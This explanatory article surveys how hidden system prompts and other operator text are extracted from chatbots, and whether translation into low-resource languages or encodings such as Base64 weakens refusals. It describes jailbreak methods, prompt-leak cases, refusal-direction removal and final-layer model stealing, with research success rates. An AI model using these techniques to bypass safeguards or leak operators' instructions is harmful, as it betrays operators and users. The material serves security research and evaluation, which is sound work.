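# Extracting Hidden Text from Language Models Through Other Languages, Encodings and Tool Formats

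## What a deployed model keeps hidden, and the claim about languages

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time. Most people use one through a chatbot or assistant run by a company or developer, called the operator. The operator writes instructions for the model, describes the tools it may use, and gives it search results or database records. Users see almost none of this material, but for several years some have been getting chatbots to repeat it.

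One claim about how they manage it is that models understand languages such as Javanese, Tagalog or COBOL better than their safety training covers them, so a request that fails in English may succeed in one of these. This claim combines several separate ideas, and distinguishing them requires some terms. The first is hidden text, which is text that a deployed model reads or writes but that the operator does not show to the user. It includes the system prompt, the tool definitions, some tool outputs and the model's hidden reasoning.

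### How the input is put together

Take an invented lamp shop with an assistant on its website and one tool, which looks up stock. A customer asks whether a brass reading lamp is available. By the time the model writes its answer, its input has four parts, in this order:

| Part | Who supplies it | Content in the example | Does the customer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop | Help customers politely; offer no discount above 10 per cent; do not discuss suppliers | No |
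| Tool definition | The shop's developer | A stock lookup that takes an article number | No |
| User message | The customer | A question about the brass reading lamp | Yes |
| Tool output | The shop's database | Three in stock; next delivery on 14 May; purchase price 31 euros | Only what the model passes on |

The system prompt is the operator's instructions, placed before the user's first message. A tool definition describes, in a fixed format, a function the model may call and the arguments it takes. The model cannot open the stock database itself, so it writes a call containing the article number. The shop's software runs the lookup and adds the result, called the tool output, to the text the model reads before it replies. In the example, that output includes a purchase price, and only the model's own behavior can keep the price out of the answer.

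All four parts reach the model as one sequence of tokens. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that the system prompt and the user's input are both strings of ordinary language, so the model cannot tell them apart by data type and has to rely on its training and the wording. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web page field and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database will never treat the contents of the field as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent, because inside the model there is no "data" or "instruction", only the next token.

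The sequence still has some structure. A chat template is a fixed layout that uses special tokens to mark which parts of the input come from the system, the user, the model or a tool. OpenAI documents one for its gpt-oss models, the harmony format, which covers conversation roles, the model's reasoning and its function calls. The models do not work correctly without it. But the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence, and a model treats text after a system marker differently from text after a user marker because its training rewarded that. This separation is weaker than a boundary that software enforces.

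Models learn to keep text hidden mostly through safety tuning. This stage comes after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and it teaches the model what to refuse and whose instructions to follow. Safety tuning gives the model only a tendency to behave this way. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025), an entry in a widely used list of security risks for language-model applications, says that developers can train a model not to reveal its system prompt, but that this does not guarantee the model will always comply.

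For that reason OWASP prefers a check outside the model, such as an output filter, which blocks a reply before the user sees it. The operator knows the system prompt, so the filter can compare each reply with it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes two ways to do this in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning: searching the reply for a particular word or phrase, or counting the runs of words that the reply shares with the prompt. Both match strings of characters, so they can miss a prompt that the reply reveals in another language.

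Hidden reasoning is the step-by-step text that many models write before their answer and that the provider withholds or summarises. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers not to show this text to end users, because it may contain harmful content and may reveal things the developer did not mean to disclose, such as rules from the instructions. In the lamp shop example, a model deciding whether to give a customer 15 per cent off will probably write down the 10 per cent limit, so the rule will appear in the hidden reasoning as well as in the system prompt.

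### Injection, jailbreak and extraction

The evidence on languages is hard to interpret unless one distinguishes "prompt injection" from "jailbreak", terms that writers on the subject often use interchangeably.

Prompt injection is input written to make a model follow it instead of the operator's or user's instructions. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides in their CV an instruction to approve the application, and the model follows it.

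A jailbreak is input that makes a model give an answer its safety tuning should have prevented. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* reports a jailbreak of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Rufus refused to help a customer find an item of clothing, then gave researchers who were testing it a detailed list of places to obtain dangerous chemicals.

Prompt extraction means recovering a hidden system prompt by querying the model. NIST defines the term slightly more broadly, to include other text in the model's input that a user would not normally see. In the best-known early case, Stanford student Kevin Liu got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its instructions with a short request in plain English, according to IBM.

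These categories overlap, and specialists have argued over where to draw the lines. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in September 2022, wrote in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”* (2024) that an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts jailbreaks and direct prompt injection under a broader heading, "direct prompting attack", which covers any attack by the system's main user.

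Researchers report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain what the model should have withheld, as judged by a stated test. If the test counts an attempt as successful when the model explains how to make a weapon, the rate measures jailbreaks, not how likely the same model, asked in the same language, is to recite its system prompt. The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous questions much more thoroughly than to keep a text confidential, or the reverse.

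An attempt to extract hidden text can come from the user or from a third party. A customer who asks the lamp shop's assistant for its system prompt sees the reply directly, and can try another wording or another language if the first attempt fails. If the assistant could also read web pages, someone else could plant the same request in a page. That person can't access the conversation or see the reply, so they gain nothing from a leak unless the model also sends the text somewhere. Operators can block such channels without changing the model's training. Willison notes that Amazon dealt with one problem of this kind by preventing its assistant from producing links at all. The customer's attempt exposes the shop, while the planted request may expose the customer. Security researchers call the planted version indirect prompt injection, and IBM dates its first published description to February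 2023.

A system prompt can also leak without an attack on the model. OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one in a program that gives people a chat interface to models of their choice. When an ordinary user logged in, the program's response included the system prompts that administrators had set.

### Hidden text is not the model's parameters

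People who announce that they have extracted a model's "internals" have almost always obtained hidden text. The word more naturally refers to the model's parameters, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts to shape its behavior. Researchers have recovered some parameters of commercial models through ordinary paid access, but their method has little in common with extracting hidden text.

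*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) targets a model's last layer. This layer takes an internal list of h numbers, where h is the "hidden dimension", a measure of how wide the model is. It multiplies the list by a matrix W, with l rows and h columns, to get l scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. A further step turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. In the LLaMA models, for example, l is 32,000 and h is between 4,096 and 8,192.

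The attack works because the model computes each list of l scores from only h numbers, so all the lists it can produce lie in a space of h dimensions. An attacker sends the model more than h random prompts and stacks the resulting lists into a matrix Q. After the first h lists, each new one is a linear combination of the earlier ones. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits Q into components and gives each a size. About h of the components are large and the rest are rounding error, so the attacker can find h by looking for the sharpest drop in size.

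The decomposition also yields W multiplied by an h-by-h matrix that the attacker cannot determine this way. In trials on six open models, whose true dimensions are public, the method's estimate of h was off by at most one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the model effectively using only 757 of its dimensions.

Commercial services do not return all the scores, but some did return the probabilities of the top few tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they named. From many such answers, the researchers could rebuild the full list. For under 20 dollars, they recovered the whole final matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, with hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the dimension, for under 200 dollars, and estimated that recovering the matrix would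 cost less than 2,000 dollars in queries. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), describes how a refinement of the attack narrows down what the unknown matrix could be and looks for traces of the layer underneath.

The prompts in this attack are random, so their content does not matter and the model has nothing to refuse. Safety tuning plays no part in the attack or the defense, and providers responded by restricting what the interface returns. The attack yields a table of numbers that contains none of the operator's instructions. Prompt extraction, by contrast, depends on wording, so a claim about Javanese could only concern this kind of attack. It also has to get past the model's tendency to refuse, and it yields text that the operator can rewrite the same day. NIST likewise treats "prompt and context stealing"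 and "model extraction" under separate headings.

### From Bing Chat to the collections of 2026

Prompt leaks are about as old as public chatbots. Researchers at Preamble privately reported the prompt injection flaw to OpenAI in May 2022, according to IBM, and the data scientist Riley Goodside made it widely known that September. Bing Chat's instructions leaked in 2023, including the codename Sydney and an order not to disclose it.

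Rickard included this text in an early collection, alongside the prompts of Snap's MyAI, the search engine Perplexity and GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot Chat. Snap's prompt instructed the model to act as the user's friend and not to admit that it was pretending. Copilot's prompt instructed the model to refuse requests for its rules because they were confidential and permanent. Marvin von Hagen got them anyway by posing as an OpenAI developer. Willison (2023), in *GitHub Copilot Chat leaked prompt*, remarked that trying to prevent such leaks only made them more embarrassing. His remark is part of a longer argument about whether prompts should be secret.

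The prompts have since grown. In Rickard's collection, Perplexity's prompt is a single paragraph. *Claude's System Prompt* (Breunig, 2025) describes the instructions for Anthropic's chatbot as a long document full of tagged sections and hotfixes. A year later, the Washington Post reported on a collection of prompts obtained by Ásgeir Thor Johnson, an Icelandic hobbyist. in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, a Greek report based on the Post's article, puts their length at 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot.

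Operators write such long prompts because a prompt is the easiest way to change what a model does. After Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced an antisemitic tirade in July 2025, the company deleted an instruction not to fear offending people, according to in.gr. Retraining the model would have taken far longer. Willison (2026), in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, reproduces a passage that informs Anthropic's Claude that two Anthropic models were suspended in June 2026, after Claude's training data ended.

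OpenAI's programming tool Codex had instructions not to mention goblins, trolls, raccoons or pigeons unless the user's question clearly called for it. Few users know what such instructions contain. RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026) summarises research that examined 1,309 real system prompts and found that 89 per cent of participants in its user study wanted more transparency about them.

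This history offers little support for the claim about languages. Liu and von Hagen both used English to get some of the most famous leaks, and in.gr reports that Johnson persuaded the chatbots but doesn't explain how.

### The claim in four premises

Practitioners do report that changing the language can help. Kevin Breen, who directs cyber threat research at the security company Immersive Labs, told The Stack that when an attack fails in English, "doing it in French will sometimes give you different results." Breen gives no rate, he is speaking of prompt injection in general, and "different" may not mean "successful". His example also fits the usual explanation poorly, because French is among the best-documented languages in the world. The claim about Javanese and Tagalog concerns low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, however many people speak them.

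NIST gives the theory that Breen leaves out. It lists translation into a less common language as a case of mismatched generalisation, a failure in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety tuning does not cover. It also lists encodings, which rewrite a text by a reversible rule. Examples are Base64, which turns any data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and ciphers that swap one letter for another. NIST is mainly discussing jailbreaks, but it adds that many of the same techniques apply to extracting information. It cites a result in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60 per cent of prompts for certain models and datasets, but the sample query it prints is in ordinary English.

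Written out in full, the claim has four premises:

1. The model understands the language.
2. Its safety tuning holds less well in that language than in English.
3. That difference releases hidden text.
4. The released text is genuine.

If a model has seen little Javanese, it may be worse both at understanding the language and at refusing requests in it. The claim holds only if refusal suffers more than understanding, since a model that fails to refuse because it didn't understand the question has leaked nothing. We also can't assume that what holds for Javanese holds for COBOL, a mainframe-era programming language that nobody uses for conversation.

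The argument depends most on the third premise, because that premise extends it from jailbreaks to hidden text. The premise is also a causal claim. Suppose a user asks for the system prompt in Tagalog and gets it in Tagalog. The model's refusals may have been weaker in that language, as the claim requires. Or the model may have been willing to comply in English too, and an output filter that looks for English strings missed the Tagalog text. In the second case the flaw is in the filter, and more safety tuning in Tagalog would not fix it. Telling the two explanations apart requires at least a comparison with the same request in English, on a system whose filters are known.

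As for the fourth premise, a model asked for its instructions can invent some. Such a confabulated prompt reads like a plausible system prompt, but no operator wrote it. People can invent evidence too. In spring 2026, screenshots that appeared to show McDonald's support assistant debugging Python code went viral, but a source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no sign of it and that the images were probably fraudulent. Chipotle had said that the picture in a nearly identical story a month earlier was made in Photoshop. The goblin rule in Codex was real, although it looked at least as much like a joke. *Zákaz trollů, goblinů a holubů. Interní pravidla OpenAI zní jako pořádná satira*, published by cdr.cz, reports that the rule was in a published instruction file for several models, and that Nick Pash, an OpenAI employee, denied it was a publicity stunt and described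 it as a practical fix for something the model kept doing.

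## Why safety training can reach less far than understanding

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, for why jailbreaks work even on models with extensive safety tuning. NIST applies the second explanation to translated requests.

### Two ways for safety tuning to fail

Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and these objectives can conflict. An attacker exploits competing objectives by adding text to a forbidden request so that refusing goes against the other two. For example, the attacker tells the model to begin its answer with a phrase of cheerful agreement. That instruction is harmless in itself, so the model's training favors following it. Refusals rarely follow such a phrase in pretraining text, so the model tends to go on to answer the request.

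Mismatched generalisation occurs because pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety tuning does, so the model can follow requests in forms where it never learned to refuse them. It involves no such conflict, and the two failures probably need different remedies. More safety examples in Javanese might fix a mismatch in Javanese, but they would do little about an English prompt that sets instruction following against refusal.

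Wei and colleagues tested about 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests and labelled every answer by hand. To test the theory of competing objectives, they compared pairs of similar prompts. GPT-4 answered seven of the 32 requests (22 per cent) when told to begin with an agreeable opening, and two when told to begin with a neutral greeting. It answered eight (25 per cent) when given rules that banned the usual wording of refusals, and none when those rules were inverted. These results fit the theory well because only the content of the instructions changed within each pair. However, the numbers are small, and Claude answered none of the requests when told to use the agreeable opening.

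The evidence for mismatched generalisation is less direct. It comes largely from requests written in Base64. GPT-4 could follow these and refused them less often than requests in plain English, while GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't follow them. Wei and colleagues inferred that safety tuning had included few or no such inputs, but they couldn't check this on proprietary models and acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect. The Base64 attack was also much stronger when the model had to answer in Base64 too. They took this to mean that what the model has already written in its answer affects whether it refuses, which is also how the agreeable opening works. The two explanations are therefore hard to separate, even in the main example of mismatched generalisation.

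*Jailbroken* listed translation as a further case of mismatched generalisation, but none of the attacks in its results was a plain translation into another human language, so its theory was not tested on languages such as Javanese and Tagalog. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two-part account as a "prominent hypothesis" and the causes of these failures as insufficiently understood.

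Combining the methods worked best. One attack that combined an encoding with several competing-objectives tricks got GPT-4 to give on-topic answers to 94 per cent of the requests. This makes anecdotes about languages harder to interpret, because when a role-play in Tagalog succeeds, the reason may be the role-play rather than the language.

### What "better than" means in numbers

The claim about languages compares two abilities, so it needs a number for each. Let u be the chance that a model understands a request in a given language, and let r be the chance that it refuses a forbidden request that it has understood. A model that hasn't understood a request can't do what the request asks, except by luck, so:

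chance of compliance = u(1 − r)

The figures in this table are invented:

| Invented case | u | r | u(1 − r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language with abundant text | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| A language with a moderate amount of text | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| A very rare language | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

In the first language, the model understands nearly every request and refuses nearly all the ones it should. In the second, it understands slightly fewer but lets through 30 per cent of the forbidden requests it understands, so it complies almost nine times as often as in the first. Refusal is weakest in the third language, but the model understands only one request in five there, so it complies roughly half as often as in the second. The risk can therefore be highest in a language that the model knows well but its developers neglected in safety tuning, rather than in the rarest language.

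By the same formula, compliance is higher than in English when 1 − r grows by a larger factor than u shrinks. Between the first case and the second, 1 − r grows tenfold while u falls by about 13 per cent. Compliance can be higher even when understanding is poor. With r at 0.70, it exceeds the first case once u passes 0.10.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that attacks on GPT-4o Mini had a success rate 0.23 higher in Yoruba than in English. For Aya 101, a multilingual model, the rate was 0.35 lower in Yoruba. The study attributes this to poor comprehension, which it scored at 0.28, rather than better safety. Measuring only the attack success rate would therefore have made Aya 101 look safer in Yoruba than in English.

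Some tests make the opposite mistake of counting every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, so a confused or irrelevant answer raises the compliance rate even though the attacker has gained nothing. A bad translation can distort the result in either direction. For example, the model may understand the translated prompt but have no reason to refuse it because the harmful request has been lost. In one widely used set of test prompts, a request about hot-wiring a car had turned into one about warming a car.

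Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that mistake while trying to separate the causes of failure statistically. They borrowed item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. In their version the pupils are language models and a safe answer is a correct one:

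P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For ability, θ is the model's general robustness and δ adjusts it for the language. For difficulty, β is how hard the prompt is in English, γ is how hard the language is in general, and τ is any further difficulty that this prompt has in this language. α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

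None of these terms is u, because an answer that shows incomprehension can pass as safe. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked for incomprehension in xAI's Grok models, the only models that showed signs of it. They found it in 2.2 per cent of the answers, and correcting for it changed the jailbreak rate by less than 1 per cent. If that check is right, u is close to 1 for these models in all ten languages tested, and most of the difference between languages comes from r.

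A single r for each language is still a simplification, because refusal also depends on how the attack is worded. In *aiXamine* (2026), which scored models on several styles of jailbreak, a model's best and worst scores differed by 47 points on average, so resisting one style gave almost no assurance that a model would resist another. The type of harm matters less. Zhang and colleagues found that a model that refuses one type usually refuses the others as well, which suggests a common mechanism.

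### One direction for refusal in many languages

The formula doesn't explain why r would fall from one language to the next, but interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, offers part of an answer. At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Earlier studies suggest that models often represent the same idea in similar ways in different languages, and that models trained mainly on English often use English as an intermediate step. If a Tagalog request and its English translation produce similar activations, safety tuning in English could also affect how the model responds to the Tagalog request.

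Whether it does depends on how models represent refusal. The experiments described in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) began by averaging a model's activations over a set of harmful prompts, averaging them again over harmless prompts, and subtracting one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations. Call it v, scaled to length 1, and let x be the activations for a new prompt. The product v·x is then a score for how far the prompt lies along that direction. Two operations on x test whether the direction matters:

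- Removal: x becomes x − (v·x)v, which sets the score to zero.
- Addition: x becomes x + λv, which raises the score by λ.

Removal largely disabled refusal in chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Addition made the models refuse harmless requests.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, asked whether each language has its own refusal direction. They translated the prompts into 13 languages and removed the direction found with English prompts. Compliance with harmful requests rose sharply in all of them. Removing directions found with German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked just as well, and compliance in the other languages approached or exceeded 90 per cent. The directions for different languages were also roughly parallel. Refusals in German and English therefore appear to use the same mechanism,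 which safety tuning in English can install for both.

But the same models refused less often in some of these languages before anyone removed anything. A refusal mechanism that is shared across languages can still be triggered too weakly in some of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses whenever a prompt scores above 5. In English, harmful prompts score 8 on average and harmless ones score 2, so the model refuses most harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones. In another language, the averages are 4 and 0. Harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, but most now score below 5, so the model answers them too.

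Researchers disagree about why the scores fall short. Wang and colleagues attribute it to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. The two kinds of prompt formed distinct clusters of activations in English, but the clusters were less distinct in other languages, and the harmful prompts that the model answered lay between them. To test cause and effect, they took the average difference in activations between harmful prompts that the model had answered and those it had refused, and added it to the activations of the refused prompts. The model then answered between 20 and 70 per cent of them. When they subtracted the difference from the activations of the harmful prompts it had answered, the model refused nearly all of them.

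That experiment is better evidence than the measure of how distinct the clusters are. By that measure, Yoruba prompts were more clearly separated than German ones in two of the three models, although all three refused far less often in Yoruba.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, consider poor separation of harmful from harmless prompts an incomplete explanation. They studied the same three models in 23 languages and found that the models refused 88 per cent of harmful requests in high-resource languages but 44 per cent in low-resource ones. They scored prompts along a direction derived only from high-resource languages and measured separation by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC was above 0.85 in most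 of the 23 languages, including some in which a model refused less than a quarter of harmful requests.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same when every score drops by the same amount. Aziz and colleagues found a drop of this kind for harmful prompts in low-resource languages, much as in the invented example. When they added the direction back, the models refused more, though they had to add more of it in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. They then built a classifier that decides for each prompt whether to add or remove the direction, and set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. Averaged over the models and six low-resource languages, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests widened from about 34 points to 54.5. So few examples could hardly have taught the models what harm is in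 Khmer or Amharic, so the models probably had most of the information already.

This doesn't explain every failure. In the Qwen model, the classifier had caught about two thirds of the harmful requests that still got an answer, and had added the direction for them. And even if researchers can detect harmfulness from a model's activations, the model may not use that information.

The dispute matters for how u and r relate. If Aziz and colleagues are right, a model can understand a harmful request well enough to answer it, represent it as harmful, and still not refuse, so r can be low while u is high, which is the dangerous middle case in the table. If instead weak understanding blurs the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, u and r should tend to fall together, and fewer languages should combine a high u with a low r. Both accounts can be partly true, since one is based on how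 compact the clusters are and the other only on the order of scores along a line.

The shared direction is less effective in some low-resource languages. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the study by Wang and colleagues. Adding the English direction reduced one model's compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58 to 28 per cent in Yoruba. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on a single model, Qwen2.5-14B. The Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to the English one, and removing it almost eliminated refusals in English. But adding the English direction lowered compliance only from 88 to 41 per cent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 per cent in Tajik.

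Directions found with Bashkir or Tajik prompts did much less. Because the model was complying with so many harmful requests in these languages already, Ivanova measured the effect of a removal as a share of the increase that was still possible:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

On this scale, 1 means every remaining refusal disappeared and 0 means no effect. The Tajik direction scored 0.00 on Tajik itself, and the Bashkir direction scored 0.01 on English. The Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one at the layer Ivanova used, but the two lined up better about five to ten layers later. The signal may therefore exist in Bashkir but appear at a different layer.

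Ivanova counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, so the figures for Bashkir and Tajik probably include answers that made little sense. For Belarusian, she also reports an attack success rate of 16 per cent, compared with a compliance rate of about 24 per cent. She had the least confidence in the Bashkir translations, which she checked without being a native speaker. Belarusian also has more text available than the other two languages and is closely related to Russian. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety training transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech, so the amount of text may be only part of the reason the results differ.

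All three multilingual studies found their directions by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. None tested whether a request for a system prompt, which isn't harmful in that sense, scores high on those directions.

### Whether larger models close the gap

Wei and colleagues argued that the gap between safety training and understanding is not limited to small or old models. Larger models represent languages better, so their safety tuning might spread along with their other abilities. But they can also follow requests in more forms, and nothing guarantees that their refusals will cover the new forms. Wei and colleagues called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

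The last two rows of the table, which are invented cases, can be read as one rare language in a small model and then in a large one. Understanding rises from 0.20 to 0.85 and refusal from 0.30 to 0.70, but compliance still rises from 0.14 to 0.26. Refusal would have to reach about 0.84 to keep compliance at 0.14. Growth can therefore make a model more dangerous in a language even while its refusals there improve. Once understanding (u) is near 1, it can't rise much further, and further gains in refusal (r) lower the risk. So the objection could be right about a very large model but wrong about a mid-sized one.

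There is evidence on both sides. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) tested three generations of Qwen models that accept images as well as text. Newer and larger models were safer on average, but safety improved more in high-resource languages. The gap between these and other languages grew from 2.5 in Qwen2 to 7.0 in Qwen2.5 and 11.9 in Qwen3. This widening gap is evidence against the objection, although safety tuning may have changed between generations along with everything else. *SoK* (2025), a study of GPT and DeepSeek models, reports that jailbreaks succeeded more often as models grew. It concludes that size and the method of safety training together determine robustness.

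Other results favor larger models. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment*, training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on high-resource languages gave the best combination of safety and answers in the user's language. The 8-billion-parameter version sometimes became less safe when trained to stay in that language. Still, safety training in English alone didn't make the models safe in other languages, even for the same categories of harm.

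*UbuntuGuard* (2026) had models judge whether conversations in African languages broke a written policy, which is a different task from refusing. Larger models did much better overall, and the study describes size as a "multilingual safety buffer" that can't replace safety data written by local experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss models were an exception, as the larger one scored lower. Extra safety tuning raised the 20-billion-parameter model's score from 75 to 78 but lowered the 120-billion-parameter model's score from 65 to 52.

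The results for the big commercial models fit a simple version of the theory least well. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations of models from five families, and 22 of them gave unsafe answers most often in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Many are the same model at different randomness settings, so they amount to far fewer than 22 independent cases. The pattern also appeared on a second set of prompts, where it extended to some GPT configurations. It correlates more closely with the developer than with model size, which suggests that choices in safety tuning matter more than scale, though Zhang and colleagues say they have no explanation for the mechanism.

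Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, found something similar in Korean, which has far more text available than Javanese. They gave models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro matching harmful requests in English and Korean, most of them wrapped in jailbreak tactics such as role-play. The Korean versions produced less harmful answers. When Lee and colleagues removed the tactics and asked directly, the closed commercial models were still slightly safer in Korean, but the open models were less safe in Korean than in English. Korean had seemed safer partly because the jailbreak wording worked less well in it than in English.

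## Evidence from natural languages, including Javanese and Tagalog

The claim that safety tuning is weaker in low-resource languages rests largely on two studies from 2023. Both measured jailbreaks rather than prompt extraction, and both tested OpenAI models that are now several generations old. Their figures are still cited, sometimes without the test conditions.

### Twelve languages on GPT-4

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, took 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, an English test set, and put them into 12 languages with Google Translate. They sent each translation to GPT-4 and translated the answer back into English. Then they sorted the answers into those that engaged with the request, those that refused it, and those that were unclear. These are the results, in per cent, for English and seven of the other languages:

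| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear | Complied, leaving out unclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53 | 17 | 30 | 76 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43 | 45 | 12 | 49 |
| Hmong | 29 | 5 | 67 | 86 |
| Guarani | 16 | 18 | 66 | 47 |
| Bengali | 13 | 81 | 6 | 14 |
| Thai | 10 | 86 | 4 | 11 |
| Hindi | 7 | 92 | 2 | 7 |
| English | 1 | 99 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is calculated from the others. If GPT-4 gave unclear answers mainly when it had not understood the request, the column roughly estimates how often it complied with requests it had understood, which is the 1 − r in u(1 − r). On that reading, GPT-4's safety tuning barely worked in Hmong, but it understood so little Hmong that most attempts failed. Zulu was more dangerous because GPT-4 understood more of it and still seldom refused.

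The estimate is rough because some of the unclear answers were translations of the request into English, which a model can't produce without understanding some of the request. In other unclear answers, GPT-4 misread the request, for example by taking a "script" for hacking to be a theatre script.

None of these languages reaches 79 per cent, the study's best-known figure. To get it, Yong and colleagues pooled the four low-resource languages at the top of the table and counted a request as successful if GPT-4 complied with at least one of the four translations. Each request therefore had four chances. If the outcomes in the four languages were independent, the pooled rate would be:

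1 − (1 − 0.53)(1 − 0.43)(1 − 0.29)(1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.84

The real figure is a little lower, presumably because a request that failed in one language was more likely to fail in the others. The average for a single language in this group was 35 per cent.

Pooling is a sensible way to measure the risk from a persistent attacker, since translation cost two cents per thousand characters and trying four languages took little more effort than trying one. But English had only one attempt per request, so comparing its 1 per cent with the pooled 79 per cent mixes the effect of the language with the effect of trying again. Pooling also raised the rates for better-documented languages. Four medium-resource languages had individual rates of 2 to 13 per cent and a pooled rate of 22 per cent, while four high-resource languages other than English had individual rates of 1 to 7 per cent and a pooled rate of 11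 per cent.

A role-play jailbreak in plain English, copied from a public website, worked on the same GPT-4 model 56 per cent of the time. It succeeded slightly more often than prompts in Zulu, the most successful single language, and produced more detailed answers.

### Javanese in MultiJail

Neither Javanese nor Tagalog was among those 12 languages, but Javanese was in the other founding study, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). Deng, Zhang and colleagues built a test set called MultiJail by having native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages. They classed a language as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1 per cent of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages used in pretraining. Javanese, Swahili and Bengali were in this group, although Bengali has some 285 million native speakers.

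The study had two settings. In the "unintentional" one, the model received only the translated prompt, as it might from a Javanese speaker who did not intend an attack. In the "intentional" one, the researchers combined the translated prompt with the English text of a role-play jailbreak, the same one Yong and colleagues used for comparison. The figures below are percentages of the 315 prompts. "Invalid" means the answer was irrelevant or not a natural sentence.

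| Setting | Model | English, unsafe | Javanese, unsafe | Javanese, safe | Javanese, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.6 | 8.6 | 80.0 | 11.4 |
| Unintentional | GPT-4 | 1.0 | 11.4 | 75.2 | 13.3 |
| Intentional | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 72.1 | 71.4 | 22.5 | 6.0 |
| Intentional | GPT-4 | 28.3 | 52.4 | 45.4 | 2.2 |

With plain requests, Javanese raised the number of prompts GPT-4 answered unsafely from 3 to 36. GPT-4 still answered three quarters of the Javanese prompts safely.

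In the intentional setting, ChatGPT was slightly less likely to give an unsafe answer in Javanese than in English, and its Javanese rate was the lowest of all ten languages. The English jailbreak had already overcome most of its refusals, so changing the language could have little further effect. GPT-4 resisted the jailbreak much better in English, but its unsafe rate nearly doubled in Javanese, to its highest in any of the ten languages. It still gave fewer unsafe answers than ChatGPT in all ten languages in this setting. GPT-4 was less safe than ChatGPT in Javanese only with plain requests, and that small difference is weak evidence that a more capable model can be more exposed in a language its developers neglected.

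The jailbreak instruction worked best in English. When Deng and colleagues translated it into the language of each prompt, ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe responses fell from 81 to 59 per cent, with the largest drops in low-resource languages. They suggest that the model did not understand the long translated instruction well enough to follow it.

The claim about Javanese also needs a measure of how well these models understood the language, which the study lacks. Deng and colleagues measured general ability with two standard multilingual tests, XNLI and X-CSQA, but neither includes Javanese. The closest substitute is the invalid rate. Only about one in eight of GPT-4's answers to plain Javanese prompts was irrelevant or incoherent, which suggests that it understood most of the prompts, but a relevant and coherent answer is weak evidence of understanding.

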